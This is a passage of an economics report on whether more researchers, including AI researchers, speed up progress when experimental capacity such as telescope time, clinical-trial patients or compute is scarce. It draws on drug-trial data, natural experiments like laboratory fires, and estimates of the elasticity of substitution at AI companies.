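Observatories have responded by reviewing most proposals less closely. Webb's discussion panels grade all their proposals, then meet to discuss only the top 30 to 35 percent, and reviewers of the smallest proposals don't meet at all. ESO asks applicants to review each other's proposals, and its expert panels now evaluate only 30 percent of proposals, which account for 76 percent of the requested time. Review by applicants is useful because the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals.

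### Getting more from each observation

Much of astronomy relies on the fact that many researchers can reuse the same observation. Most observatories let the team that requested the data keep them private for a year, then open them to everyone. Since the 2000s, papers that use archived Hubble data have outnumbered papers by the teams that requested the observations. Extra astronomers can therefore raise output a good deal without any extra telescope time.

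The Webb institute is shortening the period when the telescope's data are private. In the programme that began in July 2026, data from 28 percent of the observing hours become public as soon as they reach the archive.

Archives contain only what someone once thought worth observing, with the instrument and exposure time that suited the original question, so they are a poor source for answering questions nobody had thought of. Archival research also requires money for salaries. In that same Webb round, the institute accepted only 24 of 231 proposals for archival and theoretical research, even though these needed no telescope time. That is about 10 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for new observations. The scarce input here is money to pay researchers, so a field with rationed machines can also be short of labour in some areas.

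In particle physics, the thousands of members of a collaboration share data from one set of collisions, and teams within it divide up the questions. The field therefore doesn't have to run the same experiment many times. This arrangement also makes outsiders dependent on the collaboration, because a detector with about 100 million sensing elements takes years to understand.

### Theory ahead of tests

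When experiments are slow, some researchers turn to work that doesn't need them. Peter Higgs and others proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists waited 48 years for the test. Theorists developed supersymmetry in the 1970s, and nobody has found any of the particles it predicts. Its advocates can often adjust the theory to make those particles heavier, so the Large Hadron Collider can rule out particular versions but hardly the whole idea.

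While theorists wait for data, they can write many papers about a weak signal. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a slight excess of photon pairs at an energy of about 750 billion electronvolts, which might have come from an unknown particle. Over the next eight months theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it. By August 2016 the two experiments had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared. It had been a random fluctuation, of the kind that turns up when physicists search in many places. Some of the papers worked out methods that apply to other particles, but it took a few more months of collisions to settle whether the excess was real.

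AI has made such papers easier to write. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares the number of preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them, in the first eight months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The number rose 33.5 percent in mathematics and 16.5 percent in physics. The larger rise in mathematics is consistent with AI raising output most where results are easy to check, but two fields are too few to establish the pattern, and the physics total mixes theory with experiment.

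Long construction times also affect researchers' careers. CERN's member states approved the LHC in 1994, and it first produced collisions 15 years later. Many students who joined in between wrote theses on simulated data or detector parts, and some left before the machine ran. A physicist who starts a doctorate today on a collider planned for the 2070s would retire before it opened.

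## Drug development and the limit set by clinical trials

Drug development is short of patients for trials, much as the Webb telescope is short of observing hours. A patient can usually try only one experimental drug at a time, and doctors may need a year to see whether it works. Meanwhile, much of the laboratory work before a trial has become many times cheaper.

### From the laboratory to an approved drug

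Most projects begin with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists screen large collections of compounds for ones that act on the target, improve the best of them, and test the results in cells and animals. These tests are proxies for trials in people, and they often predict the results of those trials poorly. Jack Scannell, co-author of the screening model in the section on statistics, told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90 percent of projects fail in people, though presumably nearly all had worked well in animals or cell lines.

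Companies then test the remaining drug candidates in three phases of human trials. The table gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as repeated in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | Participants | Question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
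| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares gives a candidate entering Phase 1 a 6 or 7 percent chance of passing all three phases. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates that the chance is under 5 percent and that the three phases take 10.8 years on average. It puts the cost at $671 million, including failed programmes and the cost of capital. Other estimates are much higher, such as ProMarket's figure of about $2.6 billion to bring one drug to market, most of it spent on trials and their failures.

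Late-stage trials are large because some patients recover and others die whatever the treatment. Suppose a fifth of patients die under standard care and a new drug would cut that by a quarter, to 15 percent. A trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. Detecting the same proportional cut takes 2,005 patients per group if a tenth die under standard care, and 247 if half do.

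Money relaxes some of these limits. A company can pay more hospitals to take part, but each hospital has a limited number of patients who fit the criteria and agree to join, and spending more doesn't shorten a one-year follow-up.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Scannell and three co-authors named the drug industry's long decline in research productivity Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Scannell puts the total fall at about a hundredfold in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Over the same decades, DNA sequencing, compound screening and protein structure analysis improved greatly, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while research spending climbed.

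The 2012 paper offered four explanations, and Scannell still considers them broadly right for the period up to 2010. One, called "better than the Beatles", compares drug companies to musicians competing with Beatles records that are nearly free and that listeners never tire of. A new drug for high blood pressure has to beat good older drugs that are off patent and sell for about a tenth of their former price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 percent. Companies therefore move to diseases where past research has mostly failed.

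Trials also need more patients when existing treatments are good. In the figures above, lowering the death rate under standard care from 20 to 10 percent more than doubled the number of patients needed to detect the same proportional reduction in deaths.

The "cautious regulator" refers to safety rules, which the United States tightened in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Requirements grew after each later scandal, and regulators rarely removed any. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what the public expects, and few people would want doctors to experiment on patients as freely as they did in 1950.

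"Throw money at it" is the habit of responding to problems with more staff and bigger budgets, which companies could afford until about 2000 because profits were high. The "basic research–brute force bias" is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a compound's chances of success in people. In both cases, companies add research labour, or machines that replace it, without getting more drugs out of their trials.

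Eroom's law alone doesn't prove that trials were the constraint. The number of drugs approved per dollar equals the number of candidates a dollar takes into trials multiplied by the share that succeed. According to Lubroth's summary of the 2012 argument, that share stayed flat for fifty years. Nearly all of the hundredfold fall in approvals per dollar would then come from the rising cost of each candidate, as in the invented history of the chip industry where tests became 18 times more expensive. This inference is loose because the cost of a candidate includes laboratory work, and because better molecules and harder diseases can offset each other and leave the success rate flat.

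Scannell argues that the industry has plenty of ideas, since chemists can make a practically unlimited number of compounds and many possible targets remain untried. In his account, laboratory tests have become worse at predicting which drugs will work in people. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted this well, but the drugs they identified became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the diseases and therefore in the models. The remaining diseases, such as Alzheimer's and advanced solid cancers, have no good models. Researchers can go on using a bad model for decades, partly because it never identifies the drug that would end the search.

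This would explain why drugs became more expensive even as screening became much faster. Companies also have little reason to fix the problem, because once an early trial shows that a target works, competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the model that found it. Scannell used to run a consultancy on the validity of disease models, so he has a stake in this explanation. The evidence for it is mostly the history of which diseases got good drugs.

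### The partial recovery after 2010

The decline in the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Ringel and co-authors reported in 2020 that the number had risen modestly, while Scannell more recently told Lubroth that it has been roughly flat since 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since the years before 2010, but each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Financial returns have done worse. In recent years they were probably below the cost of capital, although the new obesity drugs may have raised them lately.

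Scannell again attributes the upturn to better proxies. Geneticists can now identify patients whose disease comes from a fault in a single gene, and laboratory models of that fault predict fairly well what will happen in those patients. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where single genes matter less. Rare diseases also allow smaller trials and high prices, so better models are only part of the reason for the shift.

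The number of drugs in development has doubled, according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, while the FDA has continued to approve around 50 a year, including 50 in 2024. Formation Bio runs trials, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that trials are the bottleneck. The larger pipeline may also contain weaker candidates, and because candidates take about a decade to be approved, some of the growth may not have led to approvals yet.

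### Competition for patients

Many drug companies pursue the same few targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) counted 37 targets with at least 50 drugs each. These make up about 2 percent of all targets in active research but account for about a quarter of the drugs in development. A known target carries less scientific risk, so each company's choice makes sense on its own, but the companies then need the same kinds of patients for their trials.

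Cancer immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumours, is the clearest example of this limit. The first drugs to block PD-1, a brake on immune cells, won American approval in 2014, and within a few years companies and hospitals had registered thousands of trials of such drugs, mostly in combination with other treatments. Fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer joins a treatment trial. More than 300 clinical programmes now target CD19, a protein on the surface of certain blood cells, according to liangchang's *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology, and Why AI Could Make Crowding Worse*. If each programme needed only 100 patients, together they would need more than 30,000, many of them people with blood cancers whose earlier treatments had failed.

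AI may make the crowding worse. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) describes why Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who is generally optimistic about AI, expects this. He argues that models that design molecules work best on targets with plenty of published data, and that small teams can now do design work that once took a large company. Booth counts more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular targets, and expects companies to compete for trial patients and for the laboratories that test for toxicity. He concedes that patients may gain if the best of a hundred similar drugs wins, though investors would lose because they would have paid for all hundred. He expects the problem to get worse for three to five years before it gets better.

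#### COVID-19 trials

The early months of the pandemic were close to an experiment in suddenly adding researchers to a field. By the middle of 2020, scientists had planned more than 2,000 studies of drugs against COVID-19. Tikkinen, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 clinical trials*, judged that most had produced little or no directly useful information.

The main problem was that the trials were too small. Among trials registered by 3 April 2020, the median randomised trial planned 134 patients per treatment group. If a drug would cut deaths from 20 to 15 percent, a trial with two groups of that size has about a one in five chance of detecting the benefit. An adequate trial needs 1,812 patients, enough to fill nearly seven of these small trials. One or two of the small trials would typically report a benefit, and the rest would find nothing clear. Statisticians can combine small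 trials afterwards, but only if the trials used comparable doses, outcomes and control groups, and many had no control group.

Many trials never recruited the patients they had planned for. *External control arms* describes a survey of 516 randomised trials registered in the first hundred days of 2020. By October, about 30 percent had not started or had stopped, and about 10 percent had results. Of the fourteen teams that explained why they had stopped, eight said that cases had declined. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, warned that similar trials running at the same time might be reducing each other's recruitment.

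In January 2021, Janet Woodcock, who directed the American government's work on COVID-19 treatments, estimated that only 5 percent of more than 400 trials under way worldwide were randomised and large enough to give a statistically reliable answer (PharmTech, 2021). She also described shortages of research staff and supplies. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* used looser criteria and found that 29.9 percent of early trials on the American register were likely to be informative. The two figures cover different sets of trials, and the higher one is based more on what researchers planned than on what they achieved.

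The pandemic suggests that adding researchers can reduce research output when every team is free to start its own trial, because each new trial draws patients and nurses away from others that might otherwise have reached a useful size. The CES formula does not capture this effect, because in it extra labour may add nothing to output but cannot reduce it.

#### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, which began in March 2020, enrolled Covid-19 patients from hospitals across Britain in a single trial instead of many small ones. Doctors entered a few details about each patient, and a computer assigned the patient at random to usual care or to one of several treatments. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. By June the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many small trials were also testing, did not help, and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among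 patients on ventilators by about a third.

This kind of trial is called a platform trial. It tests several treatments under one protocol and can drop or add them as it goes. It needs fewer patients because the treatments share a control group. Five separate drug trials like the one in the example would need ten groups of 906 patients, or 9,060 people. One trial of five drugs with a shared control group needs six groups, or 5,436 people, which is 40 percent fewer. Dal-Ré, Caplan and Voo (2022) credit RECOVERY and three other platform trials with giving useful answers about the safety and benefits of medicines in a reasonable time.

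So better planning substituted for experimental capacity, and by a large factor compared with the scattered trials. This planning consisted of coordination: a few people wrote one protocol and thousands of hospital staff followed it. The hundreds of teams with their own protocols achieved less. RECOVERY also had advantages that most drug research lacks: one national health service treated the patients, they all had the same disease, and the outcome was known within a month. Companies with rival patented drugs have less reason to share a trial.

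### Drugs discovered with AI

AI-discovered drugs are a direct test of whether a field where trials are scarce speeds up when ideas are easier to generate. The success rates usually cited for these drugs come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and co-authors at Boston Consulting Group, which reviewers were still relying on in October 2026. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 of the drugs had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 had succeeded. That is 88 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry historically. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40 percent.

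*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies process it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that chemists can't improve by designing a better molecule.

The Phase 2 rate comes from only ten completed trials, implying four successes, which is too few trials to support this reading firmly. That result is compatible with any true success rate between about 12 and 74 percent. The comparison also depends on the baseline. Many reviews give 40 percent as the historical norm, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook uses a current industry average of 29 percent. AI drugs look better than ordinary ones against that lower figure.

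The Phase 1 advantage is unlikely to be chance, since 21 successes in 24 imply a true rate of at least about 68 percent. But it may exaggerate what AI contributes. Bender and co-authors point out that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from their own announcements.

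Even if both rates are right, AI would not increase the number of Phase 2 successes if the number of Phase 2 trials is fixed. Suppose the industry can run 50. At a 40 percent success rate, 20 would succeed whether or not AI designed the drugs. Filling those 50 places takes about 95 Phase 1 trials if 53 percent of candidates pass and 57 if 88 percent do, so AI would save about 38 Phase 1 trials, which are the cheapest. To get more drugs, companies would have to run more Phase 2 trials or choose better drug targets.

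Several AI-assisted drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Most drugs fail, so these failures are weak evidence about AI. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people in the field disagree about whether it counts, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. A September 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" (quoted in Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*).

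#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The work from choosing the target to refining the compound took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

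Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks. The result is promising because lung capacity normally declines in this disease, but the trial split its patients between a placebo and several doses, so each group was small.

Insilico dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks, a design that Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls surprisingly traditional. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and to have first results in December 2029. Each hospital would therefore enrol about six patients in 26 months, or one every four months. Adding hospitals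 might shorten enrolment, but not the year of treatment that follows.

Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years after it identified the target at the end of 2019. If the laboratory work had taken four or five years, the total would have been 13 or 14 years, so AI has shortened the total by perhaps a fifth to a quarter. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the laboratory stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

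#### Speeding up the trials themselves

AI could also speed up the work that surrounds a trial. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects it to help with statistics, cleaning up the data once a trial has enrolled its patients, and writing documents for the FDA. He doubts it will help much with finding hospitals, negotiating with them and enrolling patients, where he thinks the large costs are. Robert Nelsen, another investor, is more hopeful about the long run, but says models of biology need more data on cells and populations, and regulators need to move faster.

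Computer models accurate enough to predict a trial's outcome would remove much of the need for patients. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that developers won't get such models by training on data from cells and animals, and will need many more small early trials to learn about human biology. That would make patients even scarcer at first. Scannell similarly says that companies training AI on poor laboratory models only increase the number of wrong answers they can generate per second. He is more enthusiastic about the few firms that start from human data and use AI to get more out of it.

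Insilico plans something similar on a small scale. It will measure patients' proteins in its Phase 3 trial to learn how rentosertib works and which other diseases it might treat. Researchers can then use the data from these patients to study new questions after the trial, as astronomers do with telescope archives.

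## Natural experiments that changed the number of scientists or their equipment

Drug companies hire chemists and open trials mainly in the diseases where they expect to succeed, so their records can't show what extra chemists would have achieved with the same trials. Most long-run data have this problem, because promising research gets more money, which pays for people and equipment at the same time.

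A fire, a war or the fall of a government can change either the number of scientists or their equipment and leave the other roughly the same, regardless of how promising the research is. Economists usually study these natural experiments by comparing affected scientists with similar unaffected ones, before and after the event. If output falls from 10 papers a year to 6 in the affected group and from 10 to 8 in the other, the event accounts for two of the four lost papers. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way and the event changed nothing else that affects output.

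### Dismissed scientists and bombed universities

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied two shocks to German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered political opponents, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Both shocks hit some departments much harder than others, so he could estimate the effect of each.

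In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its facilities cut it by about 0.05. Only the drop in output from losing scientists persisted in the long run.

The loss of people initially did four times as much damage as the loss of facilities. If research followed a Cobb-Douglas function whose weights add up to 1, this ratio would imply weights of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for facilities, whereas many models of AI research assume equal weights. With these weights and σ = 0.7, unlimited labour could raise progress to at most about 43 times today's level, compared with 5 times under equal weights.

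There are good reasons not to apply that figure to AI research. The dismissed scientists included some of the best in the world, so a department that lost a tenth of its staff often lost more than a tenth of its talent. Damage to buildings is also only a rough measure of lost experiments, since scientists may save their instruments or borrow a colleague's laboratory. Some of the work, such as mathematics, needed no laboratory.

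### Laboratory fires and floods

An accidental fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in January 2002 destroyed two cancer research laboratories. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was the genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 such events between 1980 and 2012, mostly in North America and Europe, including fires, storms, technical failures and attacks by activists. They left out accidents caused by scientists' carelessness and events that killed or injured scientists. They then matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist elsewhere who worked in the same research area and had a similar career and publication record.

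The affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers than their matches, or about 0.6 fewer a year. The gap opened immediately and showed no sign of closing after as long as 20 years. The drop in output was largest for the most cited work, at about 28 percent for papers in the top 5 percent by citations and about 14 percent for papers in the bottom half.

Several checks suggest that the missing equipment was the cause. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage kept publishing as much as their matches. Those who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment also did, within the margin of error. Among those who lost between $1 million and $10 million worth, output weighted by journal standing fell by about 26 percent. The number of papers on which the scientist was first author, usually the person who did the work, didn't change. Papers on which the scientist was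 last author, usually the person who provided the laboratory, fell by 18 percent. Middle-author papers fell by about as much, which fits the explanation less well, though laboratory heads often lend materials to other teams.

#### Equipment that money can't replace

The type of equipment lost mattered more than its price. Baruffaldi and Gaessler distinguish generic equipment, which a scientist can buy, from specialised equipment, which a scientist has to make, such as a purpose-built instrument or a strain of mice. Losing only generic equipment reduced weighted output by about 6 percent on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, and nearly all of the decline came in the first two years. Losing specialised equipment caused a lasting decline of about 24 percent.

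Their model explains this with one equation for a scientist's output R:

R = (1 − i) × A × K^β

K is the stock of specialised equipment, A is how fruitful the topic still is, β measures how much equipment matters, and i is the share of working time spent building equipment instead of producing results. A scientist does best by building equipment first and producing results afterwards. After a fire destroys equipment, the scientist has to build again, with less of a career left and with older general-purpose tools, so K stays below what it would have been without the fire.

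The model also predicts that losing equipment can free a scientist to change topics. A falls as a topic is worked out, but a scientist with a large K will stay with it because a new topic means starting again from nothing. A fire removes that reason to stay. Consistent with this, heads of older laboratories recovered part of their output and moved to new subjects, while heads of newer laboratories did neither. Scientists with very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment published about 60 percent more than the scientists they were matched with, presumably because insurance or the university replaced it with something better. That result comes from a small group, and the age of a laboratory is correlated with the age, funding and contacts of its head, so Baruffaldi and Gaessler don't claim that obsolescence alone explains the pattern.

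In 1989 a fire at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the world's largest breeder of research mice, killed about 400,000 animals and left North American biologists short of particular strains (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020, *Fire and Mice*). The shortage mattered most to scientists who had no substitute for their strain. Baruffaldi and colleagues found that affected scientists published more on topics new to them.

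### Why the two studies disagree

The damage from lost facilities faded in Waldinger's study but was permanent in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's. The studies cover different periods and fields. Waldinger studied departments in the 1930s and 1940s, while many of the modern laboratories in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study do biology or medicine, where researchers spend years breeding animals and collecting samples.

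Waldinger followed departments, whereas Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individual scientists. A department can rebuild and replace scientists whose work has stalled, so a bombed department could recover fully even if the scientists who worked in it never recovered.

The main reason is probably the kind of equipment lost. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, much as the bombed departments did, so the studies' findings are consistent on this point.

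Some specialised equipment is also the product of researchers' work, which makes labour hard to separate from experimental capacity. The strains at Santa Cruz took 14 years of work to develop, and other experiments could then use them. More labour can rebuild such strains, and a large enough team might do it faster, although breeding animals takes a fixed time per generation. But the people who use a telescope or a stock of chips cannot produce another by working more.

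### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly added researchers to American mathematics. Soviet mathematicians had worked in isolation for decades and had specialised in different subjects from Americans, such as differential equations. After 1992 more than a thousand of them emigrated. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, count 336 who moved to the United States, where about 29,400 mathematicians were already active.

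Soviet émigrés increased the number of mathematicians in the United States by only about 1 percent, but between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American, who published 6.8. In the ten subjects where Soviet mathematicians had been relatively strongest, the émigrés' share of papers published in the United States rose from almost zero to about 12 percent. It stayed below 4 percent in the ten subjects where Americans had been relatively strongest.

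Mathematics needs few experiments, so one might expect extra researchers to increase output almost in proportion to their number. Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States also brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

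Borjas and Doran calculated the correlation between the spread of each American's earlier papers across 63 subjects and the Soviet spread. After 1992, an American whose work matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years. That is about a third of the average American's output. Hardly anyone matched perfectly, though, and among the most productive Americans the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.6. At 0.6, the loss is about 1.3 papers over the 17 years. Before 1990, the Americans most exposed to Soviet competition had been publishing slightly more each year, so their later decline did not continue an earlier trend. The decline was no smaller 10 to 15 years later.

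Total output barely changed because the émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote. Measured by citations, the émigrés' work more than made up for the loss, but the gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

The field lacked paid posts. Mathematics departments that grant doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell at the 82 leading departments. In 1991 an unprecedented 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. Mathematicians in competition with the émigrés moved to lesser institutions or stopped publishing, and Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that Americans left the areas that received many émigrés. They suggest that readers' attention was scarce too, so that reasonably good papers went unread.

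Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were generally larger in those that received more émigrés and in those whose mathematicians published more in international journals. This suggests that competition for both jobs and journal space played a part, but the comparison is fragile because it uses two explanatory variables and only ten countries.

Research labour as this report defines it may have grown little in Borjas and Doran's study, because a fixed number of posts pays for a roughly fixed amount of research time. Much of what happened was that better mathematicians took the places of others, so the study doesn't show that extra researchers add nothing. AI researchers don't need faculty posts, which removes that limit, but someone still has to read what they produce. Borjas and Doran also couldn't measure the loss of proofs that displaced mathematicians never wrote,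 any of which might have become the foundation for something more important.

### Adding a machine and giving one up

Britain's Diamond Light Source, a £380 million synchrotron in Oxfordshire that opened in January 2007, is a rare case of a sudden increase in experimental capacity. The government first planned to build it at Daresbury, near Manchester, the site of the older machine it would replace. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity paying part of the cost, preferred Oxfordshire, and the government agreed after a heated public dispute. *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013) treats Daresbury as the runner-up and compares how research changed around the two sites.

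Relevant research within 25 kilometres of Diamond rose by about 6 standard deviations relative to Daresbury, and the effect disappeared farther away. The increase included work in related fields that didn't use the machine. According to What Works Growth's *Where top science gets done*, which summarises the published version, the increase came from new scientists rather than existing ones who moved.

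The capacity therefore attracted labour, as one would expect if the two are complements, so the study can't separate their effects. Its estimate is also of the local gain. The national gain was smaller, because some researchers told Helmers and Overman that they would otherwise have used synchrotrons abroad. The comparison may exaggerate even the local gain, because the runner-up site, Daresbury, lost capacity when its old machine closed in August 2008, just as Oxfordshire gained it. The estimate of 6 standard deviations looks so large partly because most places in Britain produce very little research of this kind.

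The United States gave up the main experiment in nuclear weapons research after September 1992, when it carried out the last of more than a thousand explosive tests. Its weapons laboratories have since relied on supercomputer simulations, which physicists check against records of the old tests, and on smaller experiments that reproduce parts of an explosion. The laboratories have continued to judge the weapons reliable. They appear to have replaced much of their testing with labour and computing, but no comparison group went on testing with the same staff and goals, and much of the work is secret. The goal also changed from designing new warheads to maintaining old ones, which is easier to do without explosions.

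### From a tenth to a hundredfold

Most of these shocks are far too small to show what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by ten or a hundred. The table gives the results of the CES formula, with equal weights, for a small loss of staff and a large loss of equipment.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10% less labour | 90% less equipment |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | output falls 5.3% | output falls 82% |
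| σ = 0.7 | output falls 5.2% | output falls 76% |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | output falls 5.1% | output falls 68% |
| σ = 2 | output falls 5.1% | output falls 57% |

A hundredfold increase in labour would double progress if σ = 0.5 and multiply it by 30 if σ = 2. But to tell these two values apart using a 10 percent cut in staff, a study would have to measure the fall in output to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The margins of error in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's estimates are about a hundred times wider. Waldinger's figures can indicate how much people and facilities each matter near the usual mix of the two, but not how that changes when one becomes abundant.

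The destroyed laboratories are a closer match to a situation with many researchers and few experiments. A laboratory that keeps its staff but loses nine-tenths of its equipment has ten times as much labour per unit of equipment, as it would if its labour had risen tenfold. A typical laboratory's equipment and materials are worth between $250,000 and $1 million, so scientists who suffered more than $1 million in damage probably lost most of what they had. Their output fell by only about a quarter, much less than the predictions in every row of the table.

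Insurers, universities and disaster funds replaced much of what burned, usually within a few years, so the lasting shortage was much smaller than nine-tenths. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that scientists can do a great deal with little equipment. Nobody recorded the size of the lasting shortage, so the study can't be used to estimate σ.

Of these natural experiments, only the arrival of Soviet émigrés added researchers. They increased the number of mathematicians in the most affected subjects by 12 percent, and a tenfold rise in researchers would be about 75 times larger. Such a rise would also include fields that depend on scarce experiments, which mathematics does not.

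The studies do agree that researchers respond by moving to other questions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment, biologists who couldn't get their mice and mathematicians who faced new competitors all did so. A large supply of AI researchers might shift towards questions that need fewer experiments, as Davidson expects. However, the scientists whose laboratories burned recovered only part of what they had lost by changing subject, though each had only one career's worth of labour to start again with.

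## Estimates from AI companies' spending on staff and computing

The most direct evidence on the elasticity of substitution (σ) in AI research comes from prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay since 2014, and σ can be estimated from how much companies responded by using more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu got their two opposite estimates this way, using data on four leading AI companies.

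### From prices to σ

Whitfill and Wu suppose that a company decides how much research effort it wants in a year, then buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that delivers it. In the cheapest mix, another dollar spent on staff adds as much effort as another dollar spent on computing. For the CES function, this condition becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing and a company doubles its computing per employee, σ is 1 and computing keeps the same share of the research budget. If the company instead quadruples its computing per employee, σ is 2 and computing takes a larger share of the budget, even though it has become cheaper relative to staff.

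The method doesn't require measuring research progress, which is hard to do. But it assumes that companies chose their mix of staff and computing well, and it needs figures that they rarely publish.

The data cover Google DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. They give each company its own constant, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within companies over time.

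The table gives σ for two choices of input, raw research compute and the number of near-frontier experiments. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
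| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to fixed proportions. In the CES formula with equal weights, a σ of 2.58 means that multiplying labour by 100 would make progress about 35 times faster.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

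A hypothetical company grows from 100 to 1,000 staff while wages stay the same and the price of computing falls to a tenth. Its research compute and largest training run both grow a thousandfold.

Computing per employee has grown a hundredfold, while wages have grown tenfold relative to the price of computing. Since 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, so staff and computing look like substitutes.

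Computing can also be measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows. The company can run as many of these as before, because its research compute and its largest training run grew by the same factor, so experiments per employee have fallen to a tenth. Each experiment needs a thousand times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much. Since this hundredfold rise in cost came with only a tenfold fall in experiments per employee, σ is 0.5 and the inputs look like complements.

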